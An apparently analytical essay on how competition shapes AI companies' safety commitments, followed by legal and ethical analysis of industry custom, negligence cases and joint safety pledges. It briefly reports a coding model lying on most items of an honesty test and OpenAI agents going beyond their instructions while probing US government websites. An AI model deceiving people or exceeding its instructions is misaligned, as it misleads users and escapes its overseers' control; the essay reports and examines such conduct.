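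Some gaps in testing are common to the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies, found that none had run trials with people to measure how much its flagship model helps them do something dangerous. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Each company could have skipped the trials without copying the others, because such trials are slow and expensive, as Anthropic found when it supported one in biology. Any of the nine could still truthfully say that skipping them is industry practice.

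### Three disputes about what a rule covers

Companies have also disagreed with critics about whether their own frameworks applied to a particular release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three such disputes and gives the companies' replies. It draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

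In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model rated High for cyberattacks. Critics said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to measure. This defence is weak because OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked the ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

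The same month, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test, but it left the public unable to confirm that.

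xAI's rule was easier to apply. In August 2025 it promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that loss of control may be a bigger risk with such a model, because it can take actions and not merely answer questions. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside a limit that was already generous.

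None of these replies mentioned a competitor. Competition is a plausible motive for OpenAI, which released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. But when companies write and interpret their own rules, wanting to release a product is enough reason to interpret them generously, even without a competitor's example.

Companies have cited competitors much more openly when weakening their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises, and that some had made them depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite can't have started the trend, because all three companies with competitor clauses had published them by April 2025. Anthropic published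 its clause first, so Google and OpenAI may have followed its example, although neither said so.

### Security

Companies reveal little about how they protect model weights, so the public record consists mostly of their promises. In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first put its ASL-3 protections into use, it narrowed the security standard. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before the company had to meet it.

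Anthropic justified the change with its analysis of which attackers a model at that level needed protection from, and said it would keep working on insider threats. It didn't cite competitors, and nothing in the timing suggests that they influenced the decision. The approaching deadline is a more plausible influence. The analysis may still have been right, but outsiders have more reason to doubt a company's threat analysis when the company uses it to remove a requirement days before having to comply.

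Competition can also improve security, because a company that loses its secrets may lose its advantage. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see its most sensitive work. According to the newspaper, OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI suspected was copied from its own. OpenAI was mainly protecting its business, but some of these precautions would also help against a thief who wanted to use a model to cause harm.

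### The Pentagon's demand

AI companies loosened their limits on military work before one of them refused to go further. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. When Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, it cited a global competition for leadership in AI, as much between countries as between companies.

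Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers too, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to summarise what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten safety policy took effect, he gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

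Anthropic's competitors had accepted more. Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users in unclassified settings. xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI made a classified deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. A few days later, after criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance. AI Directory later counted six providers with "any lawful purpose" agreements.

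OpenAI claimed to have kept roughly the same limits as Anthropic while accepting the language Anthropic had rejected. The difference was in who enforced them. OpenAI relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which a government can change or reinterpret, while Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions in the contract. The Pentagon had offered Anthropic written assurances that rules on domestic spying and human control would still apply, but Anthropic thought the assurances were too easy to get around.

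According to Open's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon mainly argued that a private contractor can't reserve the right to decide which lawful military actions the government may take, not that other suppliers had agreed. That is a serious argument about who should make such decisions, and it would have been just as strong if every AI company had refused. The competitors' consent mattered in practice because it gave the Pentagon other suppliers, so it could do without Anthropic.

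In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. Anthropic brought two legal challenges under different laws, and in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she found the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. But her ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* noted that the department planned to finish phasing it out by 30 September.

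Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was considering its options. Anthropic had lost the Pentagon as a customer after keeping its two prohibitions.

### Frameworks and biological safeguards

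Safety frameworks spread in two stages. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, before any joint promise required it, so they were plausibly following Anthropic's example. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline they had all agreed to in Seoul, which explains the timing better than rivalry does. xAI's document was mostly placeholders, and Gallagher notes that the complete version came six months late.

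The biological safeguards of 2025 are a better sign that frameworks changed what companies did. In May, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web, as High capability in biology and added safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

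Anthropic and OpenAI each cited their own threshold as the reason. Anthropic may have made OpenAI's decision easier by showing that a company could release a popular model with such filters, but OpenAI's models were improving quickly and might well have reached its threshold that summer anyway. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, OpenAI tightened its biology controls again in June 2026 as its models approached its highest threshold, and Anthropic took similar steps.

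### Outside evaluators

The clearest case of one AI company raising its standards after another did came in September 2026. Anthropic committed that month to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's.

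Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto what they published. In early November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. Its finding was awkward for Anthropic and alarmed people who fear that AI will soon build its own successors.

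OpenAI's programme started on 16 November with four organisations and was narrower than Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. Transluce, another evaluator, has six weeks. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

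Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when a restriction has weakened its conclusions.

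OpenAI replied, correctly, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, as Anthropic had also said when it announced its partnership with Accenture. OpenAI added that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But the lack of a standard doesn't justify giving less access than its chief executive, Altman, promised two months earlier. He had compared that access to an employee's, and few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

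It is also unclear how much credit Anthropic's example deserves. Competition is a plausible reason for Altman's earlier promise, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention that promise when it presented its programme. It described the programme as a way of meeting the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government in September. If OpenAI was following Anthropic, it did so only partly, much as the students in Zurich only partly matched each other's contributions.

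Mowshowitz objects more broadly to the race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's attempts to lead the industry encourage others to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully, and that even Anthropic's own standards are far too low. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices partly to show that they would fit in there, which would lead competitors to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. In the case of embedded evaluators, that mistake would probably do more good than harm.

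### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating, the same reasons OpenAI gave for rewriting its safety framework, and doesn't cite competitors as a reason. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold, so OpenAI was also keeping a promise.

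Its main competitor didn't follow at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

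Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's pauses may have made the delay easier to justify, but Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own initiative.

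### Can one company hold back alone?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they could support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries paused together. None had committed to pausing first. A few weeks later OpenAI disclosed that it had already paused part of its work without waiting for other companies.

OpenAI halted development twice in three months, by Condon's count, despite a weak commercial position and pressure from investors. It had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion (Liu, 2026, *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that it wasn't catching up. Gallagher recounts that in July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that investors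 wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

Anthropic's revenue also came after it had refused the Pentagon. Anthropic might have earned more with the contract, so the revenue isn't evidence that refusing was good for business. But the company could afford to refuse, because the contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 2% of its revenue that quarter. A start-up that depended on a single government customer would have faced a much harder choice.

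These cases are evidence against the claim that a company can't hold back at all unless its competitors do. They are much weaker evidence that a company could hold back for a year, or while a competitor takes a clear lead. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Liu also reported a suspicion that companies might use safety as an excuse when a training run goes badly. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, and they would learn little about what a company was willing to sacrifice from a pause that suited it anyway.

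The benefits of Anthropic's delay may also be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei could still be right to call the delay substantial, because he was comparing it with the gap between companies, and six weeks can use up a large part of a company's lead.

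Anthropic's research continues during the delay, which limits how much time the delay can gain, so that result does not show that restraint by one company is pointless. The same forecasters' estimates suggest that which activity a company delays matters more than how long it waits. They expect more from another measure that Anthropic adopted as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If this wait stayed in place as AI took over more of the research, they estimate that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

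## Does following industry custom protect a company in court?

Following industry custom helps a company defend itself in court, but it usually doesn't settle the case. American judges have said so for more than a century, and they can still decide that a whole industry was careless.

Most of these cases are about negligence. People who sue for negligence have to show that the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused them harm. Custom matters mainly to the second point. Reasonable care is the care a sensible person would take in the same circumstances, and a company can offer its competitors' practices as evidence of what sensible people do.

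In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903), the US Supreme Court rejected a railway's argument that its liability should depend on whether its staff had handled a train in the usual way. In February 1899, a brakeman named Behymer climbed onto some icy freight cars in Texas to release the brakes. The engine stopped suddenly, his trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. Some jerking is normal on a freight train, but a jury could still expect the driver to stop gently when he knew a man was standing on ice.

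### Two tugs without a forecast

The best-known case on custom began on 7 March 1928, when the tugs T. J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three coal barges. Four other tugs with tows of the same size left that afternoon and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater the next day. The Hooper and the Montrose passed the breakwater around midnight in good weather. They met a gale off New Jersey on 9 March and each lost a barge, but the crews survived.

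A government station at Arlington broadcast the weather forecast twice a day. Three of the four captains who took shelter testified that they had received radio reports of strengthening easterly winds, and two of them added that seeing other tugs head for the breakwater had helped them decide. The Hooper's radio was out of order, and the Montrose's was a home-made set that barely worked. The captain of the Montrose said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, and the captain of the Hooper said he quite likely would have.

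No statute required these tugs to carry a radio that could receive forecasts, so the owner's liability depended on what reasonable care required. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), relied on custom. A captain testifying for the tugs had said that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios. Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply working sets. On this view, the owner lost because it fell below its industry's standard.

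The owner appealed and lost again, but for a different reason. In the appeal decision, *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand (1932) found no custom among owners of supplying radios. Only one company supplied them to its tugs, and most of the radios belonged to the captains. He decided that this did not excuse the owner, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An industry can't set its own test, he wrote, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little ability to manoeuvre in a storm.

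Lawyers often quote that passage, but Hand didn't need it to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, and he held that a court can then at least say that the owners who provided them were right and the others "too slack". This narrower point could matter more to AI companies, because it doesn't require a judge to find a whole industry negligent. If one company adopts a cheap and effective safeguard, someone harmed by a competitor's product can cite it as evidence of what the competitor should have done.

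A company that relies on industry custom has to keep up as that custom changes. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, a tenant sued his landlords over injuries from the ordinary glass around his bathtub. He had evidence that shatterproof glass was becoming the industry standard. New York's highest court held that a jury could consider such evidence even if the practice wasn't universal, though it ordered a new trial because of a separate error.

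In a 1947 case about a barge, Hand expressed his idea of reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that 20 more days of testing would cost Larch $3 million and have a 1% chance of preventing $500 million of harm. P × L is then $5 million, so Larch should do the testing. Its competitors' practices matter only as evidence about B, P and L, and that evidence is only as good as the thought the competitors put into those practices.

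### When should courts trust custom?

Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, argued in a 1992 article on the history of the case that Hand gave custom too little weight. He reasoned that a custom reflects the experience of many people who bear the consequences of their own mistakes, while a judge sees one accident in hindsight and hears from witnesses the two sides chose. Epstein also thought that Hand had misread the evidence. If nearly every captain brought a radio, the industry had already solved the problem, and the two tugs lost their barges because they fell short of that custom.

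Epstein's argument works best when the people at risk deal directly with the company, as the barge owners did with the tug owner. They can demand better protection or pay less for worse protection, so the custom that survives should take their losses into account. The argument works less well when the harm falls on strangers. If $1 million of the $5 million in Larch's example were expected harm to its customers and $4 million were expected harm to people who had never used the product, a company that considered only its customers would skip the extra testing, because it costs $3 million. Its competitors would do the same, and the industry would settle on 10 days. That custom would be well tested in one sense, but nobody involved would have counted most of the harm. The worst dangers in safety frameworks, such as biological weapons, fall mainly on strangers.

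Courts have traditionally deferred to custom most in medicine. In an ordinary malpractice case, a doctor who followed the practice of competent colleagues was not negligent. Courts deferred because judges and juries know too little medicine to second-guess a whole profession, and because doctors' training and ethical duties are supposed to keep their customs sound.

The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey*, which Washington's Supreme Court decided in 1974. Barbara Helling was 32 when her eye doctors, who had been treating her for years, first tested her for glaucoma. By then she had lost much of her sight. The profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court, relying on Holmes and Hand, still held the doctors negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

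The decision also illustrates Epstein's worry, because the profession may have had a better reason for its custom than the judges realised. Even if each test took only five minutes, finding one case among 25,000 young patients would take more than 2,000 hours, and some healthy patients would get false alarms. The following year, Washington's legislature tried to restore the old rule, but the state's Supreme Court later held that doctors could still be liable in such cases.

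Few courts have copied *Helling* directly, but many have gradually moved in the same direction. The legal scholar Philip Peters found in 2000 that a dozen states had openly stopped treating medical custom as decisive. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved one on malpractice that gives juries more room to find customary care inadequate. AI companies would struggle to claim even the deference that courts traditionally gave to medical custom, since American courts have mostly declined to treat software development as a profession like medicine.

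### Promising "industry standard" protection

A company can also get into legal trouble by telling customers that it follows industry practice. The hotel group Wyndham said in its online privacy policy that it protected customers' personal information using "industry standard practices". Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that its security was so poor that the promise was deceptive, and that the poor security was itself an unfair practice. Some hotels had allegedly stored card details in readable text, failed to use firewalls and used easily guessed passwords.

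Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required, much as the opioid distributors complained about the DEA. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument and let the unfairness claim go ahead. The deception claim wasn't part of the appeal. Wyndham settled that December without paying a fine, and agreed to run a security programme with regular audits for 20 years, so no court made a final ruling on what "industry standard" meant or whether Wyndham had met it. Claiming to meet a standard is still risky because a regulator can compare the company's conduct with its own words, whereas someone who sues for negligence has to show what reasonable care required.

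The same reasoning applies to safety commitments. If Larch cuts its testing to 10 days but leaves the promise of 30 on its website, it is making a false statement about what it does now. Quietly changing the website may not protect it either. In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, settled FTC charges that it had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information collected under the old ones. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to loosen privacy promises could be unfair or deceptive. If Larch announces the cut before it takes effect, a claim that it misled later customers becomes much weaker, although a customer who had already paid for a model tested for 30 days might still have a complaint.

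These claims have limits. A statement is deceptive under FTC policy only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A business that chose Larch's model because of its medical testing could probably show this. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday would find it harder to show that a promise about biological weapons had influenced them. A broken promise is also different from a lie, because the company may have meant it at the time. Investors may have a stronger claim than users, and the SEC's case against Countrywide's executives was about what they had told investors.

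### Lowering a safeguard after admitting the danger

If Larch's model gives a patient dangerous medical advice, and a test on day 17 would have caught the fault, Larch's old promise could be evidence against it, because it suggests that Larch knew of the danger and was able to run the longer test. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that recognises a risk, protects against it and then weakens the protection because of a competitor will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A competitor that never tested for more than 10 days might at least say that it hadn't thought of the problem.

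American rules of evidence give Larch little help. They generally stop a jury from treating improvements made after an accident as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But Larch had its safeguard before the accident and dropped it.

Larch's best answer is that a company may promise more than the law requires. Indiana's Supreme Court accepted this in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), after a customer slipped on a puddle and sued, citing the store's safety manual. The court held that a company's rules may demand more than ordinary care, so breaking them doesn't prove negligence. If it did, companies would be safest having no rules. AI companies could likewise respond to such liability by publishing vaguer frameworks or none.

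The argument is weaker if other people relied on the safeguard. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The Supreme Court said the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse there, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out. A hospital that skipped some of its own checks because Larch had promised 30 days of testing could make a similar argument. The hospital would have to show that it relied on the promise, which few members of the public could do.

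Larch's reason for the change would also matter. A jury might well accept evidence that the extra 20 days had never produced new findings, but competitors' practices wouldn't explain why Larch had stopped believing it needed those days.

### Harm with several causes

A company that matched a careless competitor could argue that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues answer with a hypothetical worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, because the other four would still have caused the disease. Some courts would hold every mine liable anyway, since otherwise the worker would have no claim against anyone. In Britain, the House of Lords reached a similar result in a 2002 asbestos case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, in which nobody could tell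 which employer's asbestos had caused the disease.

The T. J. Hooper case also had several parties at fault. The barges were in too poor a condition to go to sea. One was overloaded, and its captain had protested. The other leaked a foot or more a day, and its owner's expert admitted that more than five inches made a barge unfit. Hand still upheld an order that made the tugs and barges jointly liable to the owners of the coal, and the tugs liable for half the value of the barges.

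AI cases could look like this if one person used two models to cause a single injury, for example by making a fake sexual image of someone with one and improving it with the other. They look different if an attacker used only Larch's model and Larch claims that he would otherwise have used a competitor's, because the competitor's model then contributed nothing to the harm. A court might decide that Larch's removal of its filters made no difference, but Larch would have to persuade it that this attacker knew of the other model and would have succeeded with it. Williams and colleagues describe liability as a real risk in principle but don't offer a full legal analysis.

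### What courts have decided about chatbots

In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. ChatGPT had invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. The judge gave several reasons, including that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, Walters offered no evidence against this, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The comparison with competitors helped OpenAI, but its evidence was that it did more than they did. A company that had cut its safeguards to match its competitors' couldn't make that argument.

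In the other ruling, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, killed himself. The ruling meant only that the facts she alleged could support those claims if she proved them. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much care they owed her son.

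Many more cases are pending. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three suits in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By 1 December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No appeals court appears to have settled what reasonable care requires of a chatbot's maker.

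States have mostly relied on consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes allegations that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Eight more states sued OpenAI on one day in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of their claims resemble those Meta had just settled. OpenAI can still contest all of these accusations.

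In a pending case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A safety framework might not undermine that defence, because knowing that a model could help violent people is different from knowing that one user is about to attack. The framework would be more damaging in a case about a danger that it described and that OpenAI had stopped guarding against.

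### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new AI models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

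- letting AI systems improve themselves,
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence,
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks,
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers, and
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), with Irreplaceable Education Fund as first plaintiff, quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it hard for the companies to deny that they knew of the danger, but they don't show that the companies broke a law. If warnings counted as proof of lawbreaking,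 people might stop giving honest ones.

The nonprofits' argument takes Hand's idea of a lagging industry much further. They say that what all five companies do is unlawful, so none could defend itself by pointing to the other four. But Hand held one owner liable for not providing a cheap radio, and the nonprofits want a judge to halt an industry's main product before the catastrophe they fear has happened. The companies will probably reply that such a decision belongs to lawmakers.

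The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim isn't far-fetched. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on any of it.

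Four of the same companies are also being sued for the opposite reason. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down.

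## When is it legitimate for competitors to set safety standards together?

Philosophers have long asked when people may do something undesirable because everyone around them does it. Thomas Hobbes argued that others' rule-breaking can sometimes make it permissible to break the rule too, so that honest people don't end up unfairly worse off. In 1991 Ronald Green, an ethicist at Dartmouth College, proposed five conditions for using this argument in business. In outline, common practice can justify joining in if:

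- holding back would seriously and unfairly harm your legitimate interests, or those of people you are responsible for,
- holding back wouldn't lead others to stop,
- others would do at least as much harm if you held back, in the same way or a different one, and
- joining in wouldn't lead others to start, or to do something worse.

Barclays' false LIBOR figures are a fair test of the appeal to industry practice, because honest figures made the bank look weak and probably wouldn't have changed what other banks did. But its false figures didn't replace another bank's, so they could further distort the average, and they left any bank still reporting honestly more exposed. Barclays could plausibly claim that honesty would have harmed it unfairly, but not that joining in made nothing worse.

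Richard DeGeorge, another business ethicist, replied to Green in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). He pointed out that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act, and that children try it on their parents without success. If a manager can show that holding back would cause an unfair loss and prevent no harm, those facts provide the whole justification, and the number of competitors who do the same thing is at most evidence for them.

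Criminologists have a different reason for suspicion. In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five ways in which young offenders excused breaking rules they mostly accepted. The offenders denied responsibility, denied hurting anyone, denied that the victim deserved protection, attacked their accusers, or appealed to a higher loyalty. The philosopher Joseph Heath later applied this work to business, where people often agree about their duties and it is harder to explain what makes them comply. He counted "everyone else is doing it" among the excuses.

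Larch, the hypothetical company that cut its testing, could use most of these arguments. It could say that the market left it no choice, that its marginal risk is close to zero, that its critics are hypocrites, and that it has to stay in the race to influence policy. Any of these claims could be true, even though offenders also make them. But people find such claims persuasive when they already want to act, so a company should decide what would count as a good reason before it needs one, and let someone who doesn't benefit judge the evidence.

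Green's conditions also take competitors' behaviour as fixed, but competitors can change it by talking to each other. They might agree to be more careful, so that nobody loses business by being careful alone, or they might agree to do no more than the minimum.

### Two agreements among carmakers

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four biggest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies shared patents free of charge under a joint programme, which could have sped up the work. But the department alleged that they had also agreed not to install new devices before a set date, so no company could win customers with a cleaner car.

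California's experience suggests the carmakers could have moved faster. The state required exhaust controls on new cars once it had approved at least two devices. In early 1964 the carmakers said theirs wouldn't be ready until the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices made by other companies, which brought the deadline forward by a year. The carmakers then found they could meet it with their own equipment. They settled the federal case in autumn 1969 without admitting anything, and accepted a ban on agreements to delay such devices. No court ruled on the allegations.

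The evidence in the German case is firmer because the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement.

Engineers from these companies met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue removes more nitrogen oxides, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do better. The case didn't depend on anyone breaking an emissions limit. Each carmaker could truthfully have told its customers that it complied with emissions law and followed industry practice.

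The Commission accepted some of the cooperation, such as the agreement on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks. A standard neck makes refilling easier and doesn't stop any carmaker from building a cleaner car.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine vaccine makers, including AstraZeneca, Moderna and Pfizer, publicly pledged to apply for approval or emergency use of their Covid-19 vaccines only after a large, final-stage trial had shown that the vaccine was safe and effective. The trial would have to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. Many Americans feared that the government would rush out a vaccine before the November election.

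No competition authority appears to have objected to the pledge. It set a minimum that regulators had largely defined already, and each company remained free to run a bigger trial or collect more safety data. The companies also kept competing on speed. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied for American authorisation on 20 November, ten days before Moderna.

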